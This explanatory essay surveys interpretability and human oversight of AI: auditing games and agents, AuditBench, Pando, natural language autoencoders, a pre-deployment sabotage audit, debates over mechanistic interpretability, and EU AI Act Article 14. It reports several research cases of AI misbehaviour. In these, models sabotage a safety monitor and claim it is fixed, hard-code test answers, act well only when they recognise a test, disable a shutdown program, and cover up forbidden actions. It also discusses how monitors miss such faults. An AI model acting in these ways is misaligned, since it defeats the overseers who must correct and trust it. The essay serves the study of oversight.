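A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill. Researchers have therefore replaced the human investigators with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave the 2025 game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

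Interpretability tools and data search were both important for winning, but their contributions were hard to separate. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the fictional Oxford paper but failed with one that wasn't trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore say the first autoencoder may have been mostly a complicated way of searching the training data. If so, it would be less useful to an overseer whose model had acquired a bad motive without training on documents that describe it.

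The agents are also imperfect substitutes for people. They sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't, and their developers warn against confident conclusions about which tools would help human auditors. This caution applies to all the results from AI investigators below.

### When a good tool doesn't help its user

One planted fault can't show whether a tool works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

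The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
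| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not look inside the model. They used another language model to write many varied prompts and return all the answers at once. Without this helper, the tools were no better than ordinary chat.

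Internal tools helped with some models, including the easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confession. On these, the agent won 40.2% of the time with chat alone and 46.9% on average with the five internal tools. One of the five, the honesty tool, made results worse. Going by the published figures, the other four averaged about 51%, a worthwhile gain, but continuing raw text with a helper reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools were on average slightly worse than no extra tool.

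One of Sheshadri and colleagues' main findings is that a tool can produce accurate evidence about a fault without making the investigator any more likely to find the fault. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator may not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where the investigating agent could make the model continue raw text, it never did. When the agent could choose how the model's reply began, it often picked words the model would probably have used anyway.

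Tools can also distract the agents using them. Agents that read the results of earlier automated tests questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without those results. Half of those with the results asked about ideas from the tests, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The honesty tool led models to report faults they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads.

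Finally, the investigator may see the evidence but not realise what it means. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by picking out features related to input and output formats in programming competitions. The investigating agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the fault.

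People have made similar mistakes, as most of the data scientists did with the jump at age 38 in the census model.

Tools for looking inside a model sometimes help. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and criticism of government, the agent asked the right questions and succeeded in 8. With an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that used a helper and didn't look inside the model.

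Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. However, deliberately planted faults may leave clearer traces inside a model than accidental ones. If so, the benchmark may make internal tools look better than they would in a real audit.

### Small rules inside a large model

An investigator who uses an internal tool to find a fault might have found it just as easily by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to test whether such tools reveal more than asking the model does. The researchers trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions by following hidden decision trees. Each version received ten facts about a case, but its tree used only one to four of them.

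In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy. It might follow a simple rule, such as breaking the policy when human oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The investigator's task is to recover this rule from the model.

The researchers trained some versions of the model to give the true reasons for their decisions and others to give false ones, for example by citing the user's authorisation and trust score when the rule used neither. They did not train a third group to give reasons.

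The investigators were again AI systems. GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions, plus one extra kind of help in most conditions, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict 90 other decisions, a forward simulation test like the one in the apartment experiments. The table gives the average accuracy for some of the methods.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
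|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons led to the best predictions when those reasons were true, but to slightly worse predictions than no help when they were false.

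Only two internal methods, gradients and relevance patching, helped consistently. Gradients measure how much the model's answer would change if a given input changed slightly. Relevance patching is a more elaborate way of scoring how much each input contributed to the answer. When the model's explanations were missing or false, these two methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, two of the most prominent methods in mechanistic interpretability, did not reliably help.

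Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method measures. A model represents all ten facts internally, whether or not its decision depends on them. Most of the methods mainly detected which facts were present, while gradients and relevance patching detected which facts affected the decision. In one scenario, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but no more than about 2% of the variation in scores from the sparse-autoencoder and similar methods.

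Knowing which facts mattered was still not enough to predict the decisions. With four-fact rules, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right facts from 34 to 57 out of 100, but accuracy at predicting decisions rose only from 57% to 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A full tree with four levels has 15 questions, many with their own thresholds, which the investigator also had to recover. Readers of the lender's tree face the same difficulty.

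A simple program with no access to the model's insides also did about as well as gradients. It searched for decision trees that fit the ten examples and had them vote on each new case. It averaged 77.1% when there was no trained explanation and 78.5% when the explanation was false. The program had an unfair advantage, because it was built on the correct assumption that the hidden rule was a tree, and a real overseer wouldn't know what kind of rule to look for. Still, the result suggests that a good guess about the form of a model's behaviour can help as much as looking inside it.

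Zhong and colleagues also asked an AI agent to find a better method. It tried 78 variations in about 25 hours, for about $600, and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points. Importantly, their benchmark doesn't let the investigator choose which cases to see. Without this restriction, a person who suspected that logging mattered would switch it on and off and watch the result.

### Turning internal activity into text

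The methods in *Pando* produce scores and lists of features, which someone has to interpret. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce ordinary sentences instead.

At each word it reads or writes, a language model computes long lists of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how two extra copies of the model learn to translate one of these lists into text and back. The first copy, the verbaliser, describes the numbers in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate, which requires the description to include whatever is important in the numbers.

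The researchers measure success by how much of the variation in the numbers survives this round trip:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of the numbers from their mean)

A reconstructor that always gave the average, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

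A high score doesn't prove that the descriptions mean what they seem to mean, because the two copies could develop a private code in which the choice or order of words carries information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the copies were probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

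The researchers also tested whether changing a description would change what the model did. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal activity. About half the time, the model then produced a line that fit the new plan.

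The tool has helped people find at least one real fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers then suspected the training data, where they found questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. They might have found the problem without the tool, but this case is closer to an overseer's work than any of the benchmarks are.

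### Does the model know it is being tested?

The descriptions may also help with models that behave differently when they are being tested. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which Claude could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but a description of its internal activity read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

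Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion in those runs. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% for ordinary conversations.

Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made changes that should affect how much the model suspects it is being tested. When they rewrote tests to look more like real requests, signs of suspicion tended to become rarer. When they pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from an awareness of testing, the signs increased or decreased as expected. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing tests, but that a result of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

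They also replayed the 2025 auditing game with an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Unlike the earlier sparse autoencoder, this one was not trained on the documents about the fictional paper. But it started as a copy of the faulty model, so it could draw on what that model had learned from them.

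This is the clearest evidence that an internal tool can reveal a motive without help from the training data. But the agent failed at least 85% of the time, and it had an advantage that a real overseer would lack, because the researchers applied the autoencoder to a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions included some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

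### Why fluent text can persuade without being true

The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild a list of numbers, not for being true, so a description can contain false statements as long as the reconstruction works. In the couplet example, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the conversation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns in these invented details. Statements about the general theme of a text were more often true than statements about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean history, one description correctly gave the subject but named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more reliable. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm anything important by another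 method.

Readers most want to use the claims about what the model was thinking, but they can't check these against the conversation, as they can to catch an invented quotation. The researchers' evidence about which statements to trust comes only from claims about the text, and it may not apply to claims about the model's thinking.

The descriptions' confident style adds to the problem. Without preparation, a verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text but had not seen any internal activity. They asked Opus to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. The verbaliser therefore learns to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts before it learns to match them to the internal activity. Later training improves the match, but the confident style remains, even where a statement is wrong.

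Even a true description can mislead someone who reads too much into it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions contained references to deception, which an overseer might take as proof of a plan to deceive. But these references appeared only when Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and was registering the mismatch. A separate method supported the conclusion that it had worked out the answer in advance.

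More training may not reduce false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly level during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method kept the improvement in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents one extension that reduces the number of false claims and another that lets an autoencoder use several layers and positions at once. It also reports autoencoders' scores on a set of auditing tasks. Every score improved early in training, but long training could lower some of them. So a user can't assume that the autoencoder with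 the best reconstructions is the best for an audit.

### What a human auditor added

In the most successful recent game with a human investigator, the investigator relied on reading what the models did. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed.

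An AI agent first ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours with the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur.

The AI agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other kinds of bad behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. His contribution was therefore to judge which evidence mattered, which the agents in *AuditBench* often failed to do.

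The task was fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and some stated their aims outright. One expert's results also can't show how well auditors do in general. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game in which people could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities, even with tools that read internal activity.

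### The missing trial

None of these games compares people who have internal tools with similar people who don't. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so for auditing language models. The 2025 game came closest, but its teams differed in their access to data as well as to the model's insides. Tests with AI investigators allow fair comparisons between tools, but they don't support conclusions about people.

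Studies that give people such tools tend to ask for their opinions. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), for example, describes a system meant to make analyses of language models easier to follow. Its user study collected only subjective ratings from short sessions, which can't show whether anyone would find a fault.

A proper trial would randomly divide auditors into two groups. Both would have the same time, training data and ability to question the model, but only one would have the internal tools. Each auditor would examine several models, some of them harmless, so that the researchers could count false alarms as well as faults found. The difference between the groups' results would be a version of the explanation utility that Barez and colleagues propose, applied to finding faults instead of predicting outputs.

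The main obstacle to testing whether the tools help people is finding enough auditors. Suppose half of auditors would find a fault without the tools and three quarters with them. If each auditor examined one model, a trial would need nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Having each person examine several models would reduce the number, but the researchers who built Anthropic's auditing agents consider it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a meaningful result. Trained students or engineers would be easier to find, though they might use the tools less well.

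Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders to examine models before release, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. A trial should therefore also record how confident the auditors are. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but barely improved those predictions. If fluent descriptions affect auditors in the same way, they might stop looking too soon.

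## Does a human overseer need to understand the model at all?

People rely on smoke alarms without knowing how they detect smoke. Similarly, an overseer could oversee a model without understanding it if she had tools that reliably warned her of trouble. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such tools without first explaining the whole model, and about whether a full explanation is possible.

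### The case for a full explanation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for understanding models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Engineers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line, so they can't look up why it did something. They also can't rule out deception by testing, because a deceptive model could behave well during the test. Amodei wanted something like a medical scan, which could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power even if the model had never acted on it. He aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He feared that extremely capable AI might arrive at about the same time.

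People can detect most problems in a model without fully explaining it, but according to Lindsey, a full explanation was the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. A full explanation is attractive because a partial one could always miss a fault. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the hope of reverse-engineering a model so thoroughly that researchers can "say for sure there's no deception there".

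Cammarata's work on neurons is the main recent reason for optimism. GoogLeNet's last layer originally seemed to have almost no readable neurons. Cammarata improved the network's design without changing its size or training data, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. For language models, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The recent estimate for Qwen3-32B is about 90%. The models, tools and measure all changed in between, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the improvement is real.

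Cammarata calls the improved GoogLeNet the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood. Such feelings have predicted performance poorly elsewhere, so it would help to test whether Cammarata can predict the network's mistakes. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

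The Alignment Research Center also wants a full explanation, but one for a computer program to process. The overseer would only need reason to trust the method, which she could get by testing it on models whose behaviour she can measure. The center's failure with the 432-parameter network suggests that such a method is still far off.

### The case for tools that do one job

During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating full explanation of models as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published that December, gives several reasons. Existing methods work poorly on models that reason at length and act over many steps. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce a model's internal activity with significant errors, which show no sign of going away. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable one of their parts, which makes it hard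 to tell what the part was doing.

The team doesn't rule out that full explanation could work with more time and money. But it thinks most researchers would achieve more by choosing a specific safety problem and measuring whether their methods help solve it. Nanda, who leads the team, put it more strongly in an interview. In his view, as summarised by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the most ambitious version of the field "is probably dead".

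The team's main example is Anthropic's usual safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then took the difference to get a direction that roughly represented "this is a test". When they removed that direction during the safety tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

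This method needs only two prompts and a subtraction, and the far more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough. It was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, but an overseer would need to know more before relying on the 8%, because changing a model's internal activity could itself cause bad behaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it misbehave. If researchers chose a direction because it produced the most misbehaviour, they could be causing the misbehaviour they were trying to measure.

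Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and the researchers told it that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, though its behaviour looked like a desire for self-preservation. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

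An overseer who had seen only the disabled program might have drawn a much more alarming conclusion. But the method depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing, and that may not be true of newer models.

Google DeepMind's team also regrets how it spent much of 2024. It worked on making sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's internal activity more accurately, without knowing how accurate they had to be to help anyone. Results on practical tasks were mixed. The researchers had expected a classifier built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods work better for detecting or changing a concept that researchers can already name.

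### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside broader studies of how models think. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to find out why, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

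Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that turn internal activity into text, such as natural language autoencoders. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's goal of detecting most problems by 2027 still stands, but Anthropic no longer relies mainly on a complete account of the model to reach it.

Even a good monitor would leave an overseer with difficult judgements. Suppose one action in 10,000 is sabotage, and a monitor catches 90% of sabotage but also flags 1% of harmless actions (the numbers are invented). In a million actions, it would catch 90 of the 100 acts of sabotage and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The overseer wouldn't need to understand how the monitor works, but she would need a way to tell a saboteur from a confused model like Gemini. She would also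 need to know that the monitor had missed ten acts of sabotage.

### Objections to judging tools by results

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging interpretability by its usefulness can discourage research aimed at understanding. Looking inside a model takes more effort than asking it questions. If interpretability research has to beat questioning on a practical task, only work with an immediate use may survive, and an insight that would be valuable in ten years could be passed over because a well-written prompt does better on the task now.

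A comment on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* makes the related point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Google DeepMind does leave room for curiosity, suggesting that researchers explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a practical test of whatever they found. This limit could miss a slower breakthrough, but the team has reason to accept that risk because it wants results within about ten years and is especially concerned about AI becoming very powerful within two to five.

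A tool can also do well on its test but fail in practice. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that detects only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on such lies but miss subtler deception. Barez and colleagues warn that using these methods for safety can create false confidence when the understanding they provide is partial or incorrect.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps. It credits the pragmatic side with testing ideas against real behaviour, but argues that both sides miss something. The two approaches can also support each other. For example, Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of a mechanism by using it to predict the errors their sparse model would make with brackets, and the predictions were correct.

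### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott rejected the search for mechanisms altogether in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They pointed to methods that had attracted a lot of attention and then disappointed, including heat maps of important pixels and sparse autoencoders. They also compared neural networks to the weather and the brain, complex systems whose behaviour people can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They argued that an explanation short enough for a person to read would leave out too much of a terabyte-sized model.

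Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to start with high-level properties such as honesty and look for patterns of activity across the whole network that correlate with them. Researchers can use such patterns to monitor or change a model without knowing what each neuron does. Psychologists likewise learn a lot about people without tracing individual brain cells.

The argument about length is a good reason to doubt that anyone will hold a complete explanation of a frontier model in mind. It is a weaker objection to the Alignment Research Center's plan, in which nobody has to read the explanation, and to explaining one behaviour at a time. The circuit for closing quotation marks had only 12 parts, although it came from a small model that researchers had trained to be readable.

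The argument from past failures is harder to assess. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts doubts Cammarata's claims about the field but answers the complaint that it has produced no major innovations with two examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of a picture a network was using, which helped them find a record-breaking image classifier. Later, the discovery of the circuit that continues patterns such as A B C A B led to better designs for another kind of language model. These examples show that looking inside networks can help engineers build better ones, but not whether it helps anyone oversee them.

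The sceptics and the pragmatists would often build the same tool. The "this is a test" direction in Sonnet 4.5, for example, is a pattern across many neurons, of the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and researchers found it without having to trace a circuit. The two groups are more likely to disagree when such a tool gives an ambiguous result. In the case of the rigged calculator, a search for signs of deception would have raised an alarm without showing that Claude had already worked out the answer.

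### Handing the work to AI agents

AI agents could do much of the explaining, whichever approach is right. Cammarata wants to run experiments on neurons at a scale that only agents can manage, and Google DeepMind considers teaching agents to do interpretability a promising research area.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could explain 84 circuits in small transformers. Other researchers had trained these networks to follow known programs for counting, sorting and similar tasks, so the correct explanation of each of the circuits' 163 parts was known. For example, one network tracks what fraction of the letters in a string so far are x. One of its parts marks each x, and another averages the marks.

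The agent received the circuit and five examples of its inputs and outputs. For each part, it studied its internal activity, proposed an explanation, and tested the explanation by altering that part. If the test refuted the explanation, the agent tried again. Finally, it assigned each part one of five roles and described what the part did and what task the whole circuit performed.

| Model running the agent | Roles right | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks right | Code that ran without error |
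|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models graded each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. On a sample of ten tasks, these grades largely agreed with those of human judges.

The role scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 parts had the same role. An agent that always chose that role would have been right 44% of the time. The agents did worse when they had to describe what a part did, and even the best averaged slightly more than half marks. They may also have guessed some tasks from the five examples without understanding the circuit. Most circuits were also tiny, averaging about two parts.

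The three stronger models usually proposed explanations that fit what they had observed. They more often failed when testing those explanations, because they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed, or ran out of attempts before settling on an answer. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 parts. GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. But human researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the agents may have remembered some of the answers. The agents also didn't have to find the circuit themselves, which would have been harder. Models newer than these four would probably do better.

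*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) did include a search. A user asks for features related to, say, Spanish, and an agent looks for internal signals that are stronger on Spanish text than on other text. A second agent describes each signal, tests the description on 12 passages that should activate the signal and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and then revises the description up to four times.

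One feature's original description was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but in tests the feature mainly responded to informal French. For another feature, descriptions as different as medical research and computer code did about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature had no single explanation.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando show convincingly that testing can correct a bad description of a feature. A revised description scored higher than the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because each original could be compared with up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would score highest 80% of the time by chance. The agent also used the same scores to guide its revisions and to choose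 the winner. And the percentages don't measure how many of the final descriptions are right.

### What a person still has to check

An overseer who receives an agent's report has to be able to tell whether the agent's tests could have exposed a mistake, but she doesn't have to repeat the work. Suppose the agent had tested the troubleshooting feature only on French messages about broken computers. The feature would have responded to all of them, and the wrong description would have passed. To catch this, the overseer would need to ask what happens with an English message about a broken computer and with a French one about dinner, but she wouldn't need to understand the model's weights.

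The overseer also needs to know how often the agent is wrong. She can measure this on networks with known programs and models with planted faults, because the correct answers are already known. But the agent may be wrong more often on a frontier model, where the circuits are larger and nobody has written the program in advance. To estimate the error rate on the model she cares about, she could ask people to independently investigate a random sample of the agent's findings, though she still wouldn't know which of the remaining findings were wrong.

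If the agent and the model are versions of the same system, they may share blind spots, or the agent may overlook a fault on purpose. A second agent from another company would help only if it made different errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, since their natural language autoencoders start as copies of the model they describe.

### Teaching people what a model knows

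Researchers could try to teach people to think more like a model, instead of simplifying the model until people can follow it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of AlphaZero and grandmasters.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the moves it chose from those it considered and rejected. They kept only patterns that seemed both new and teachable. A pattern counted as new if it was more useful for describing AlphaZero's games than for describing human games. To test whether a pattern was teachable, they used it to pick example positions and trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on them. They counted the pattern as teachable if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

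Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied more puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, and solved a new set. Nobody named or explained any of the patterns to them. All four did better on the final set than on the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was a single extra correct answer. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the test. Still, it is encouraging that people could learn anything from a program so much stronger than they are, without a written explanation.

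An answer in this study was correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would choose, so the grandmasters were learning forward simulation. That makes sense in chess, because AlphaZero's results show that its moves are usually good. An overseer can't assume that the model she is judging is usually right. If she learned to think like it, its mistakes might seem more natural to her, as may have happened to people who became good at predicting the apartment formula's prices.

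Teaching might work better if it included many of the model's failures, as the practice in the bike-rental pilot did. Auditing games and past incidents could provide the known failures this training requires.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or sort job applications. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

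- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

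Article 14 doesn't require anyone to understand a model's mechanism. Someone can know that a price formula fails on apartments with too many bathrooms without knowing its weights. The evidence from small models supports omitting that requirement, since people who saw the weights were often worse at correcting the formula's bad price. But a model's capacities and limitations are hard to learn too. People who saw a language model answer one question correctly often expected too much of it on the next.

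The duty to remain aware of automation bias is probably the weakest of the five. A general warning did little to help people examining faulty image classifiers unless they could also test a specific suspicion. In the apartment experiments, the warning that helped appeared beside the odd apartment and described what was odd about it. A provider could meet the wording of the law by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, but that would probably achieve much less.

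Interpretation tools can also give the false impression that an overseer is reading the output correctly. Very few of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed could explain the score axis on their charts. Being able to override an output only helps if the overseer notices that the output is wrong.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them would accept 40% of false matches (an invented figure). If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 16% of them. If the same high confidence score misled both people, that figure could be close to 40%. Asking each person to compare the faces before seeing the system's answer might keep their judgements more independent.

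Most of the people in these experiments were not trained overseers, so the results don't prove that oversight under the Act will fail. They do show that a provider can't establish that oversight works by listing the information and controls on the overseer's screen. The provider could test this by adding known errors to the system's output and counting how many the overseers catch. Airport security services already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Article 14 sets no minimum for such a test.

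It also doesn't cover the person at an AI company who decides whether a new frontier model is safe to release. Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but don't specify how well anyone has to understand a model before releasing it.
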